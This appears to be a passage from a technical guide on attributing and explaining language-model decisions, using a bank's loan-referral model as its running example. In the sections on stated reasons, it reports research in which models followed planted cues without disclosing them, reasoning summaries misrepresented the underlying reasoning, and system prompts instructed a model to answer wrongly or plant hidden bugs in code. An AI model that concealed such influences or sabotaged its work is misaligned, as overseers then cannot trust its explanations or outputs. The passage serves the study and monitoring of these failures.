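
1. Split the prompt into words, numbers and punctuation marks.
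2. For each one, ask another language model for a few close substitutes, such as "accused" or "respondent" for "defendant".
3. Collect a set of answers to the original prompt and another to the prompt with the substitute. The sample code collects 40 of each, and the experiments used a temperature of 1.
4. Convert every answer to a text embedding.
5. Compute the energy distance between the two sets, which compares the differences between the sets with the differences within each set.
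6. Pool the answers, shuffle them into two random groups 500 times, and record how often the shuffled groups are at least as far apart as the real ones. This share is the p-value.
7. Average the distances and p-values over the substitutes, and over all the places where the word occurs.

If $Y$ and $Y'$ are the two sets of answers and $\bar d$ is the average cosine distance between pairs of embeddings, the energy distance is

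$$E = 2\,\bar d(Y, Y') - \bar d(Y, Y) - \bar d(Y', Y')$$

Subtracting the last two terms corrects for the model's ordinary variation. Two answers to the same prompt will differ anyway, so a difference between one answer before a change and one after it doesn't show that the change had an effect.

The method takes many calls. The loan note has 34 words and full stops, so trying three substitutes for each gives 102 altered notes. Sampling 40 answers to each altered note, plus one shared set of 40 answers to the original, takes 4,120 calls.

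For one-word labels, plain proportions are better than the energy distance. If the embeddings of "refer" and "approve" are a distance $d$ apart, the energy distance is $2d(p-q)^2$, so the embeddings contribute only a constant. Squaring also exaggerates differences between effects. If the engineers used this distance for sentence deletions, A would score 25 times as high as C, although its effect on the probability is only five times as large. Squaring also removes the sign, so the missed payment and the steady job would both get positive scores, with no indication that one counted against the applicant and the other for her.

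Replacing a word with a near-synonym measures something different from deleting it. If "skipped a payment" and "missed a payment" lead to the same answers, "missed" gets a score near zero, even if the missed payment decided the case. A low score means that the wording doesn't matter, which is useful for testing robustness, but the fact may still be important. The method is more informative when a word should have no effect. In one of Rauba and colleagues' illustrations, a model's legal advice was sensitive to the name of the person in the case.

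The evidence for the method is thin so far. Rauba and colleagues illustrate it with a contract and a clinical note, but have no independent record of which words mattered in either. In the clinical example, none of the five top-ranked words had a statistically significant effect. They also compared the word rankings of seven models and found rank correlations between −0.07 and 0.44, which they attribute to differences between the models. Sampling noise could also produce low correlations, particularly if most words have little effect. Repeating the analysis on one model and correlating the two runs would separate these explanations. The correlation between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did stabilize as Rauba and colleagues took more samples, which suggests that noise doesn't fully explain the low correlations.

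Averaging the p-values in the last step loses information and is probably a mistake. If one substitute has a p-value of 0.001 and two others have 0.5, the average is 0.33, which hides the one clear effect. It would be better to report each substitute separately and correct for the number of tests.

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025), by the same three researchers, describes a more general test that works for any change to the input or the system. The bank could use it to test the effect of deleting whole sentences, which would avoid the problem with synonyms. A significant result means that the answers shifted in meaning, as far as the embeddings can detect. A non-significant result does not mean that the two sets of answers have the same distribution.

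### Fixed temperatures and noisy servers

All of these estimates depend on how the server samples its answers. For a model that answers immediately, dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ also divides the log-odds and every log-odds attribution by $T$. An unknown but constant temperature therefore doesn't change the attributions' ranking or ratios. The engineers could still say that A matters nearly twice as much as C, but not that A multiplies the odds by six.

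The temperature changes the number of calls needed. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "refer" is 0.988 for the original note and 0.998 without sentence C, and telling the two versions apart takes about 990 calls per version instead of 280. At a temperature of 2, it takes about 400. If the server used a temperature of 0.5 and then restricted sampling with a top_p of 0.98, "approve" would never appear for either version. C's measured effect would be zero however many calls were made, and the rule of three would wrongly suggest that the model itself gives "approve" almost no probability.

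Greedy decoding causes the opposite problem, because repeated calls should all return the same answer, apart from occasional flips caused by rounding. Counting those flips does not give the probability of "refer". If greedy calls return "refer" 70% of the time, that rate depends on how the provider batched the requests, and the model's probability could still be 0.501.

When the server does sample, rounding matters much less than any dependence between the calls. The shuffling test assumes that, if a change has no effect, the pooled answers are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them was equally likely. Sending all the original notes in the morning and all the altered ones in the evening breaks this assumption if the provider adjusts anything in between. The engineers might then wrongly attribute the difference in answers to the missed payment. Mixing the two versions in random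 order largely removes this risk. The engineers should also check that no cache returns stored answers, because 40 copies of one answer carry no more information than a single copy.

Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) point out in *llmSHAP* that random answers can also stop Shapley values from adding up to the difference in score between the full note and the empty one. With two sentences, A and C, the score of the note that contains only A enters the calculation twice, with a plus sign in A's value and a minus sign in C's. The sum is normally correct because these two terms cancel. If separate calls return 0.7 for the first and 0.5 for the second, half of the difference is left over and the total is off by 0.1.

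Naudot and colleagues propose storing the score of each partial note and reusing it. The values then add up again, and four sentences need 16 scores instead of 64. But the stored scores are as noisy as before, so a correct total doesn't show that the individual values are accurate. The engineers still have to average enough answers for each partial note.

### When the model reasons before answering

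In the examples so far, one call that returns log-probabilities has replaced hundreds of calls made to count answers. Most of that advantage can disappear with reasoning models, because the final token's log-probability depends on the one chain of reasoning the model happened to write, not on all the chains it might have written. Deleting sentence A may hardly change that log-probability, since the reasoning has usually determined the answer by then. The deletion has most of its effect earlier, by making chains that favour referral less common.

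In the earlier example, 70% of chains favour referral, and the final probability of "refer" is 0.99 after those chains and 0.01 after the rest. If only 20% of chains favour referral when A is removed, the overall probability falls from about 0.70 to about 0.21, a fall of 2.2 in log-odds. An engineer with log-probabilities who makes one call with A and one without will get an attribution of zero in 38% of cases, because both chains favour the same answer. The attribution will be 9.2 in 56% of cases and −9.2 in the remaining 6%. Each of these values looks precise, but none is close to 2.2.

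Counting answers gives the right result here, and an effect this large needs only about 13 calls per version. Log-probabilities can reduce that number, because the engineers can average the final probabilities instead of counting labels. Averaging saves more calls when the answer is still uncertain at the end of the model's reasoning. With final probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, it saves about 5% of the calls. If they were 0.8 and 0.4, it would cut the calls by a factor of about eight.

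The temperature is also harder to correct for, because it affects every token of the reasoning. A higher temperature could make unusual chains of reasoning more common and shift the overall probability in either direction, so the engineers can no longer assume that it only rescales the attributions. They are measuring the model's behaviour at the provider's settings, which is what they need to explain the bank's decisions, provided that the application uses the same settings.

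Access to the weights would not remove the need to sample. With gpt-oss-120b's vocabulary there are about $10^{530}$ possible strings of 100 tokens, and a chain of reasoning is often much longer. A bank that runs the model itself can choose the temperature, read the reasoning and rule out interference from other customers' requests. But it still has to run the model repeatedly and average the results to find the overall probability of "refer".

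## The model's own reasons and stated confidence

Attribution from text alone can take thousands of calls. With one extra call, the engineers could instead ask the model why it answered "refer" and how sure it is. It might reply "The applicant missed a payment last spring" and "90%", but both replies are more output text. The model can write a plausible reason whether or not that reason affected its answer, and a confidence figure even if no such number played any part in the decision.

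### Testing reasons with a planted cue

It is hard to check an explanation when nobody knows the real cause of the answer. Researchers get around this by adding a cause of their own. With the loan model, the test would work like this:

1. Send a note that the model approves.
2. Add the line "The branch manager thinks this one should be referred" and send the note again.
3. If the answer changes to "refer", count the added line as an influence.
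4. Check whether the model's explanation mentions the manager.

The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers whose explanations mention the cue.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They planted cues, such as an expert's suggested answer, and found that models followed the cues without mentioning them in their explanations.

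Those models reasoned step by step only because the prompt asked them to. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether reasoning models do better by planting six kinds of cue in multiple-choice questions. When a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. The unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer, so a long and careful-looking explanation isn't a sign of faithfulness.

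These percentages depend heavily on how researchers run the test. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) planted the same six kinds of cue in 498 questions for 12 open-weight reasoning models. When a cue influenced the answer, the reasoning mentioned it 69.7% of the time, with models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier result. Young suggests that blunter cues, a broader definition of "mentioning" and updates to the hosted model could explain the difference.

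The measured faithfulness rate also depends on how the reasoning is judged. Young's main results used one language model as the judge. A second method, which combined keyword matching with a panel of three models, raised the average rate to 82.6% and Qwen3.5-27B's rate from 68.3% to 98.9%. A bank that wants a faithfulness rate for its own application therefore has to measure it with cues and criteria suited to that application.

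The type of cue can matter more than the model. gpt-oss-120b scored 84.9% overall but only 16.7% when the cue was a false statement that it had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. This cue also had the lowest rate across all the models, 35.5%. Noise may explain part of that low rate, because the cue changed only about 11% of answers and reasoning models sometimes change their answers between identical runs. If chance alone moved 3% of answers to the option that the cue suggested, more than a quarter of the "influenced" cases would have nothing to do with the cue, and reasoning that didn't credit it would be accurate. Running each question several times without the cue would show how large this problem is.

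### What a missing mention means

An explanation that leaves out the cue can be accurate but incomplete. Suppose the manager's remark leads the model to give the missed payment more weight, and the model then cites only the missed payment, which was a real reason. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is a fair objection to treating every omission as a fabrication, but the applicant would still not learn that the manager's opinion had changed the outcome.

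Even an explanation that mentions the manager may be wrong about everything else. The test covers only the planted cue, and the bank mostly wants to know about ordinary notes, which contain no such cue.

A model can also do some of its computation without writing it out. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), models processed meaningless filler tokens before they answered. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 57.0% on one task and from 71.8% to 81.8% on another. The filler contained no readable reasoning, so the extra computation must have happened in the activations.

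### Influences that arrive through documents and tools

Most tests put the cue in the user's message. In a real application, it is more likely to be in a retrieved document or an account history. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, using 15 open-weight models of up to 1.6 trillion parameters.

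They asked for help with two-sided questions, such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees, and included a cue about the user's preference. The cue appeared in either the user's message or the result of a tool call, with identical wording in both places. It was either a plain summary of the preference or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer the preference.

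Gema and colleagues also set a stricter standard than a mention. Reasoning can note that the user is conservative and then argue for the conservative side without ever recording a decision to tailor the answer. They counted only reasoning that stated such a decision. If $f$ is the share of answers that follow the preference and $v$ is the share of those whose reasoning records the decision, the share of all answers with an unrecorded influence is

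$$u = f(1 - v)$$

For example, if half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning records 60% of those decisions, $u$ is 0.20.

In all 15 models, the reasoning recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a tool than from the user, and less often when the model had to infer the preference. The gap in $v$ between tool results and user messages ranged from 0.08 to 0.77. The unrecorded share $u$ was also higher for tool results in every model, by 0.03 to 0.21. Instructing the models to name the source of all relevant information narrowed the gap in $u$ for seven models and widened it for four. In four of those seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the reasoning disclosed cues in the user's message less often.

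Some of these apparent influences may be coincidences, because an answer to a two-sided question can match the user's preference even if the cue had no effect. To limit this, Gema and colleagues counted only cases in which the same model had taken no firm position without the cue. That probably doesn't remove every coincidence, and the remaining ones would lower $v$ most where the cue has the least effect. Reporting how often answers took the side opposite to the cue would help measure this. Still, the direction of the result was the same in every model, which is bad news for the bank because its application collects much of its evidence through tools.

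Reading the reasoning as well as the answer also helped little. Gema and colleagues asked another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to detect which answers had followed a preference. Its AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.73 when given the reasoning, the answer and the context. Removing the reasoning lowered its AUROC by at most 0.019 for cues in the user's message, and made no detectable difference for cues from tools. Including the reasoning improved the AUROC of a weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, in both settings, but by no more than 0.027.

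Reasoning can be used to explain a decision or to detect an influence on it, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) planted hints from an authority in factual questions. A monitor could distinguish changed answers from unchanged ones, but the researchers could not isolate a compact mechanism behind the change, despite seven different analyses of the models' internals. In their other case study, on security flaws in code, they found the relevant information in the activations and evidence that it affected the output, but a monitor did no better than always guessing the more common answer, even when it had the reference answer.

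### When users see only a summary

These studies used open-weight models because their full reasoning is available. Customers of the leading hosted models usually see only a summary, and *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that some of Anthropic's newest models omit the summary by default. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that summaries were about a fifth as long as the reasoning and sometimes misrepresented it, for instance by presenting an uncertain recollection as a definite value.

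A summary adds a second place where an influence can disappear. Suppose the loan model's reasoning mentions the branch manager in 80% of influenced cases, and the summary keeps three-quarters of those mentions. The bank's engineers, reading only the summaries, would then see the manager mentioned in 60% of influenced cases. In half of the remaining 40%, the reasoning never mentioned the manager, and in the other half the summary dropped the mention. The engineers could not tell these cases apart, so a summary that omits the manager would be poor evidence that the reasoning did too. To decide whether to rely on the summaries, they could still run the planted-cue test on them and measure how often they reveal an influence.

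An explanation in the final answer may reveal even less. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, looked for words related to the cue in 10,506 influenced cases from the same 12 models:

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

For gpt-oss-120b, the words appeared in 93% of the reasoning and in none of its 819 answers. In *Lie to Me*, Young describes this as models suppressing what they recognise, which the evidence doesn't establish. The prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, so a short reply that left out the cue may have followed that instruction. Longer texts are also more likely to contain a matching keyword, and some of the keywords, such as "source" and "evaluation", could easily appear for other reasons. The table does show that someone who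 reads only the answer will miss most of the influences that are visible in the reasoning.

### Why a label is not enough

Asking for a confidence level serves a different purpose. The bank may need to control how readily the model answers "refer", even if it doesn't need to know why.

Suppose the bank has 1,000 past applications and knows that 100 of them should have gone to a loan officer. The model answers "refer" for 80 of those 100 and for 90 of the other 900, so its true positive rate is 0.80 and its false positive rate is 0.10. A ROC curve plots these two rates against each other for every possible threshold, but a label without a score has no threshold to vary, so the bank gets a single point.

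If missing a risky loan is expensive, the bank may want to catch 95 of the 100. With labels alone, it can only refer approved applications at random, and it would need to refer three-quarters of them. That would catch 15 of the 20 missed cases but also send about 608 more sound applications to a loan officer. With a score for each application, the bank could lower its threshold and refer the most doubtful approvals first. If the score ranks risky applications reasonably well, this would take far fewer referrals.

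Changing the prompt to "refer if in any doubt" would produce a second point, but the engineers could not predict where it would fall, and they would have to validate the new prompt separately. Repeated sampling does produce a score. With ten calls per application, the number of "refer" answers can take 11 values, from zero to ten. Asking the model to state a probability takes only one call.

### Stated probabilities and token probabilities

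Stated probabilities can be well calibrated and still rank cases badly. A model that gave every application a risk of 10% would be perfectly calibrated on the bank's 1,000 cases but useless for choosing among them. A correction that only rescales the numbers, like the one Lin fitted to Jev's scores, can fix calibration but doesn't change the order of the cases.

Token probabilities seem to be better than written ones for ranking. *Probabilistic Medical Predictions of Large Language Models* (Gu, Desai and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on five medical datasets with six open models. The researchers asked each model to write a probability, and separately calculated one from the likelihood of the label token. The written probabilities were consistently worse at separating patients with the outcome from those without it, and the gap was larger for small models and for datasets in which one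 outcome was rare. The weakness on rare outcomes is serious because many clinical predictions concern them.

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, however, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that the confidence ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude stated in words was usually better calibrated than their underlying probabilities, often with about half the calibration error. Training on human feedback can distort a model's token probabilities without making the numbers it writes equally extreme. These results don't contradict those of Gu and colleagues, who mainly measured how well the probabilities separated cases, and who used different models and tasks.

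A better-calibrated confidence score can still be poorly calibrated. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that models tended to be overconfident when they stated their confidence as a number. Access to token probabilities helped only modestly in identifying wrong answers, raising AUROC in one comparison from 0.522 to 0.605, both poor scores.

Models also often state their confidence in round numbers. If the loan model only writes 80%, 90% or 95%, the bank has three usable thresholds, however many applications it scores. If 600 of the 1,000 applications get 90%, the bank must refer all 600 or none, unless it has another way to rank them.

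These comparisons mostly involve models that answered immediately, so they may not apply to reasoning models, whose final token probabilities reflect only one chain of reasoning. A stated probability could be more informative for these models, because the model can write "70%" after reasoning that raised doubts on both sides, but it could also still be overconfident. The bank can test this by comparing stated probabilities with repeated sampling on its own labelled cases, checking ranking and calibration separately.

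### LAMP and the weights that a model states

Stated reasons and probabilities can also serve as data, without any assumption that they are true. Chen, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *LAMP*, ask how the probability that a model states depends on the reasons that it states. For the loan, their method would work as follows:

1. Ask the model for a decision, its probability, and a list of factors with importance weights. It might state a probability of 0.90 and give the missed payment a weight of 0.6 and the steady job 0.3.
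2. Repeat this several times, and have the model merge its lists into five factors.
3. Change the weights slightly at random. Send the same note and factors back with the new weights, and record the new stated probability.
4. After many repetitions, fit a linear formula, $\hat p = \beta \cdot w$, where $w$ is the list of weights and $\beta$ holds one coefficient for each factor.

If the missed payment had a coefficient of 0.4, raising its weight by 0.1 would raise the stated probability by about 0.04.

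The changes to the weights must be small enough for a straight line to fit, but large enough for their effect to stand out from the noise. Chen, Ko and colleagues estimate the best size as

$$\delta^* = \left(\frac{9d\sigma^2}{n\lVert H\rVert^2}\right)^{1/(4+d)}$$

where $d$ is the number of factors, $\sigma^2$ is the noise, $n$ is the number of queries and $H$ measures how sharply the response curves. They discard any changes larger than this. With five factors, ten times as many queries would shrink the best size by only about 23%. A later version, which Chen, Ko and colleagues presented at the AISTATS conference, changes each weight in proportion to its size, so a factor with a weight of zero never moves.

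The method needs only text, so it would work on GPT-6 Astra. Chen, Ko and colleagues tested it on four hosted models from 2024 and 2025, using film reviews, prompts that look harmful but aren't, and hateful comments. The linear formula explained between 16% and 42% of the variation in the stated probabilities. They conclude that many models have locally linear decision surfaces, which seems too strong a claim when most of the variation is unexplained. Some of the unexplained variation may be random differences between calls, which no formula could explain. Sending the same weights repeatedly would show how much of it is random.

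Their second test is more convincing. They had a language model rewrite each text to reflect different weights, for instance by changing "thoroughly uninteresting" to "somewhat engaging" in a film review. The model under study then gave a new probability and new weights for the rewritten text. The formula predicted the new probability from the new weights with less error than either always guessing 0.5 or always guessing the formula's average prediction, so it also works when the text changes. However, the weights and the probability both come from the model's own report, so the test shows that they are consistent with each other, not that either describes how the model reached its decision.

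Chen, Ko and colleagues also asked people whether each coefficient pointed in the direction they expected. On clinical cases, agreement with three gastroenterologists ranged from 0.46 to 0.70, depending on the model, while the physicians' agreement with one another was 0.635. If a coefficient can point in only two directions, 0.46 is no better than guessing. Even high agreement would show only that the coefficients are plausible, and a model can produce plausible coefficients by repeating common medical knowledge.

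LAMP's main limit is that it varies only the importance the model is told to give the missed payment, which stays in the applicant's note throughout the fitting. The coefficient therefore doesn't show what would have happened without the missed payment. Deleting sentence A addresses that question. LAMP also can't assign a coefficient to a factor that the model never lists. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiment, the models' reasoning never mentioned race, so a formula built on similar explanations could easily have left it out. Chen, Ko and colleagues state that they are testing consistency rather than causes, although they later call the factors "bona-fide control dials".

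### Predicting errors with follow-up questions

Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, go further in treating a model's self-reports as raw data. After the model answers a question $x$ with an answer $a$, they ask it about 50 follow-up questions $q_j$, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" and "Are you able to explain your answer?" For each one, they record the probability of "yes" as opposed to "no":

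$$z_j = P(\text{yes} \mid x, a, q_j)$$

They then train a linear classifier on these numbers, using examples where they know whether the model's answer was right. The replies can help the classifier even when they are untrue or make no sense, for example if "yes" to some question is more common after wrong answers.

Asking many questions worked much better than asking one. On school mathematics problems, the probability of "yes" to a single question about GPT-4o-mini's confidence predicted whether its answer was right with an AUROC of 0.55, while the full method reached 0.73. On programming problems, the figures were 0.52 and 0.79. A single question did better with Llama-3-70B on one set of factual questions, reaching 0.80, against 0.90 for the full method.

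Sam and colleagues also found that the follow-up method often did better than linear probes on the model's activations. The gap was largest when they trained on one set of factual questions and tested on another. The follow-up method scored 0.90 in one direction and 0.79 in the other, while the probes scored 0.49 and 0.50, no better than guessing.

The activations may still contain as much information as the replies to the follow-up questions, since the model computes those replies from activations. The probe reads thousands of coordinates from one position, so it can easily learn patterns that hold only in its training data. The follow-up method has a few dozen inputs and runs the model about 50 more times. Someone with white-box access could ask the same questions and use the replies as well. The result is a reason to try the follow-up questions first, even when the activations are available.

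The method as designed depends on log-probabilities, but repeated sampling can replace them. In a test with GPT-3.5, Sam and colleagues replaced each probability with the average of a limited number of random draws, and AUROC fell by less than two points. They also proved that the error in the classifier's coefficients shrinks at a rate of

$$O\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n} + \frac{\sqrt n}{k}\right)$$

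where $n$ is the number of training examples and $k$ is the number of draws per question. The second term disappears only if $k$ grows faster than $\sqrt n$, so a larger training set calls for more draws.

Those draws were independent and free because they came from probabilities the API had already returned. A customer without log-probabilities would have to pay for every draw. With 20 draws for each of 50 questions, checking one loan decision would take 1,000 calls. The bank couldn't limit that expense to decisions near a threshold, because without a score it can't tell which those are. It could spend less by asking each question once and accepting noisier inputs, provided the engineers train and test the classifier under the same conditions.

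The bank could use the resulting score to send decisions that are likely to be wrong to a loan officer, but not to explain those decisions. The classifier might predict a 60% chance of error for two applications, one because the lending policy is ambiguous and the other because the model misread a date, without distinguishing between them. Its coefficients don't identify the cause either, because they describe how replies to questions such as "Are your responses free from bias?" correlate with errors across many cases. Sam and colleagues accept this limit and treat the replies as abstract inputs, not explanations.

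The same is true of their experiment with hostile instructions. They gave GPT-4o-mini system prompts that told it either to help or to answer incorrectly, and the classifier identified which kind of prompt the model had been given with 93% accuracy on true-or-false questions. For code, where the hostile prompts asked for hidden bugs, the classifier was right every time. An engineer would learn that something was wrong with the model's instructions, but would still have to find the bug.

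## Classifiers trained on embeddings from an API

The bank could also get a text embedding of each loan note from an API and train its own classifier to turn that vector into a probability of "refer", instead of asking a hosted model for an answer. OpenAI's *Introducing text and code embeddings* lists classification as a popular use of such vectors.

The provider's encoder processes the note in layers, much as a language model does, and produces a vector for every token. The provider then pools these vectors into one, for instance by averaging them, and commonly rescales the result to length 1. According to OpenAI's *Create embeddings*, the reference page for its API, a customer receives only this final vector, which has 1,536 coordinates for text-embedding-3-small.

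| Stage | Visible to the bank | Visible to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the note | Yes | Yes |
| Token embeddings, layers and pooling | No | Yes |
| Text embedding | Yes | Yes |
| Classifier's weights and training labels | Yes | No |
| Score, threshold and decision | Yes | No |

Neither company can see the whole path from the words to the decision. The bank does have a continuous score, so it can choose any threshold. It can also check whether particular past cases influenced a decision by retraining its small classifier without them, which takes seconds.

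### Exact attributions to coordinates without meaning

Suppose the classifier is a logistic regression, which computes the log-odds of "refer" from the embedding $e$ as

$$\ell = w \cdot e + b$$

where $w$ holds one weight per coordinate and $b$ is a constant. Take a toy embedding with three coordinates, $e = (0.60, -0.64, 0.48)$, and let $w = (2, -1, -1)$ and $b = 0.84$. The coordinates contribute 1.20, 0.64 and −0.48. Together with the constant they add up to 2.20, a probability of 0.90. Leave-one-out, Shapley values and integrated gradients agree on these numbers if the baseline is zero.

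The engineers still couldn't tell the applicant anything useful. They could report that coordinate 1 added 1.20, but nobody has said what coordinate 1 stands for, and it may not stand for anything. The provider could rotate the whole space without changing any distance or angle between embeddings, and a classifier with weights rotated the same way would give every note the same score. But if the new first axis pointed along $w$, the first coordinate would contribute the entire 1.36 and the other two would contribute nothing.

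Real coordinates are not quite as arbitrary as this, because some providers train their encoders to put the most useful information first. Google's API guide, *Embeddings*, reports that the first 128 coordinates of gemini-embedding-001 score 63.31 on a standard benchmark, against 68.16 for the first 2,048. The engineers can use these scores to estimate how much performance they lose by shortening the vector, but not to find which coordinate, if any, records a missed payment.

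A classifier based on word counts doesn't have this problem, and it may be nearly as accurate. *Structuring occupational accident narratives for cross-sector safety analysis* (2026) sorted statements from accident reports by their role in the accident. On reports from outside the training domain, logistic regression on fixed embeddings reached an average balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the categories) of 76.9%. This was only slightly better than logistic regression on TF-IDF (weighted word counts), which did slightly better on one company's reports. The bank should try word counts before it commits to embeddings. Word counts can mislead too, since a positive weight on "missed" would also count against an applicant who "never missed a payment", but the engineers could see why.

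### Deleting sentences and embedding the rest

Ablation gets around the unlabelled coordinates. The engineers delete sentence A, request an embedding of what remains, and run their classifier on it:

$$\phi_A = w \cdot \left(e(x) - e(x_{\setminus A})\right)$$

If the log-odds fall from 2.20 to 0.90, sentence A has an attribution of 1.30. This calculation requires no log-probabilities, and one call per version is normally enough because an embedding API doesn't sample. Counting a language model's answers, by contrast, took about 3,800 calls per version to detect an effect as small as sentence B's. If the bank has a second classifier for fraud that takes the same vectors, the engineers can reuse the embeddings of the altered notes to explain its score with no further calls.

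The cost of embedding altered versions of a file is negligible. OpenAI estimates that text-embedding-3-small can embed 62,500 pages of about 800 tokens for a dollar. For a file of 20 sentences and 500 tokens, deleting each sentence and each pair of sentences in turn makes 210 altered versions, which fit into a single request and cost about a fifth of a cent to embed.

Embeddings of the same text differ slightly between API calls. In the OpenAI forum thread *Does Embeddings have temperature?*, a developer embedded one sentence ten times with text-embedding-3-large, and the lowest cosine similarity between any two results was 0.999997. In another thread, *Embedding Model Determinism, big difference*, a developer using text-embedding-3-small reported a similarity of only 0.968 between consecutive calls for one short title.

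The engineers can calculate a limit on how much such differences change the log-odds. Two vectors of length one with cosine similarity $c$ are $\sqrt{2 - 2c}$ apart, and the log-odds can change by at most that distance times the length of $w$. If $w$ has a length of 10, the first developer's worst pair could shift the log-odds by up to about 0.02. The second developer's pair could shift them by up to 2.5, which is more than the effect of the missed payment. Differences that large seem to be rare, but embedding every version twice would catch most of them and cost almost nothing.

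Batching can cause a less obvious error. Google warns that its newer model, gemini-embedding-2, combines a plain list of texts into one aggregated embedding, whereas gemini-embedding-001 returned a separate embedding for each text. An engineer who switched models without changing the code would get a single vector for all five versions of the loan note.

Pooling also makes deletions harder to interpret. Suppose an encoder averages one vector per sentence, and the classifier's scores for A, B, C and D on their own are 6, 0, −2 and 0. The note then scores 1. Without the greeting it scores 4/3, so the greeting gets an attribution of −0.33. The greeting lowers the score only because it dilutes the rest of the note, as any neutral sentence would, and not because its politeness helps the applicant. To separate dilution from content, the engineers can replace the greeting with a different neutral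 sentence of similar length and see whether the score changes.

### What token vectors and gradients would add

Suppose the provider also returned the encoder's final vector $h_t$ for each of the $T$ tokens. With average pooling, the score would split exactly:

$$w \cdot e = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w \cdot h_t$$

Rescaling to length one multiplies every term by the same number. By the last layer, each token's vector also contains information from the other tokens, so these terms may not give the bank the explanation it wants. For example, the vector for "greetings" might contain some of the information about the missed payment.

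Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, found evidence that final token vectors are a poor basis for attribution. They studied encoders that score the similarity of two texts as $e(a) \cdot e(b)$. In one example, the word "poorly" reversed the meaning of a sentence. Attributions to an intermediate layer correctly gave the word a negative score, but attributions to the final vectors missed its negative effect. Across 1,000 test pairs, 95% of the attributions to the final vectors were positive, compared with 62% for the previous layer analyzed.

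Reaching those earlier layers takes gradients. Möller and colleagues extended integrated gradients to pairs of texts. For coordinate $i$ of text $a$ and coordinate $j$ of text $b$, the attribution is

$$A_{ij} = (a - r_a)_i \left(J_a^{\top} J_b\right)_{ij} (b - r_b)_j$$

where $r_a$ and $r_b$ are reference inputs made of padding, and $J_a$ and $J_b$ are the encoder's derivatives, averaged along the path from each reference to the actual text. Adding up the coordinates of each token gives a table with a score for every pair of tokens.

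The attributions should add up to the similarity score, and Möller and colleagues measured how far off the sum was. For one encoder's ninth layer, using 50 points along the path reduced the error to about 0.005. Attributions to the same encoder's input tokens had not begun to converge after 2,500 points, though for another encoder the error at the input was about 0.01. A small error means only that the sum is right. Picking out the top few pairs is also risky, because the highest 5% accounted for 77% of the score on average, with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points.

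The exact method also requires changing and retraining the encoder, which lowered the best encoder's correlation with human similarity ratings by 1.7 points. According to the survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), a later approximate version works on unmodified encoders, and its results correlate sufficiently well with those of the exact method.

*Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) proposed BiLRP, which replaces plain gradients with relevance propagation. It passes a score backwards through the network, and each unit divides its share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. In *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024), Vasileiou and Eberle adapted BiLRP to transformers and tested it on a task with a known answer. They trained an encoder to count the nouns that two sentences share, so only pairs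 of matching nouns should matter. BiLRP's attributions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with the correct pairs, against 0.67 for comparing token embeddings directly and 0.62 for a method based on second derivatives. The test assumes that the encoder learned to count shared nouns. The encoder's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the true counts on new sentences, so some of the mismatch between the attributions and the correct pairs may come from the encoder rather than BiLRP.

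BiLRP needs one backward pass per coordinate for each text, or 3,072 passes for a pair of embeddings with 1,536 coordinates. The bank's classifier would need only one pass, from $w \cdot e$, to score every token in the note, because its fixed weights $w$ take the place of the second text. Neither the bank nor the provider can run that pass alone, since the bank lacks the encoder and the provider lacks $w$. A provider could run it on weights that the customer supplies and return only the token scores.

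### Naming directions in the embedding

Researchers have also looked for meaningful directions in embedding space. Most methods for finding them need only the finished vectors, so an API customer can use these methods.

Sparse autoencoders, which researchers train on language models' activations, also work on text embeddings. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained one with 12,288 dictionary entries on the embeddings of about 3.8 million sentences, and it explained more than 92% of the variance in those embeddings. At 30 tokens a sentence, embedding that many sentences with text-embedding-3-small would cost the bank a little over two dollars. To label dictionary entries, *Xetrieval* (2026) collected the texts that activated each one most strongly and had a language model describe what they had in common.

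If $d_j$ is the direction of entry $j$, $c_j$ its strength in this note, $d_0$ a constant vector and $r$ the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, the classifier's score becomes

$$\ell = b + w \cdot d_0 + \sum_j c_j\,(w \cdot d_j) + w \cdot r$$

An entry labelled "late payment" might then contribute 1.1 to the log-odds. The last term, $w \cdot r$, can be large even when the autoencoder explains 92% of the variance, because it can lose a direction that varies little across ordinary text but matters greatly to a lender. The engineers can calculate $w \cdot r$ for every note, and if it is often large, the named entries don't explain the classifier. They should also test the label by adding and removing mentions of late payments in real notes and checking that the entry's value changes. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) observes that earlier work in search mostly interpreted the embeddings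 and left the search results based on them largely unexplained.

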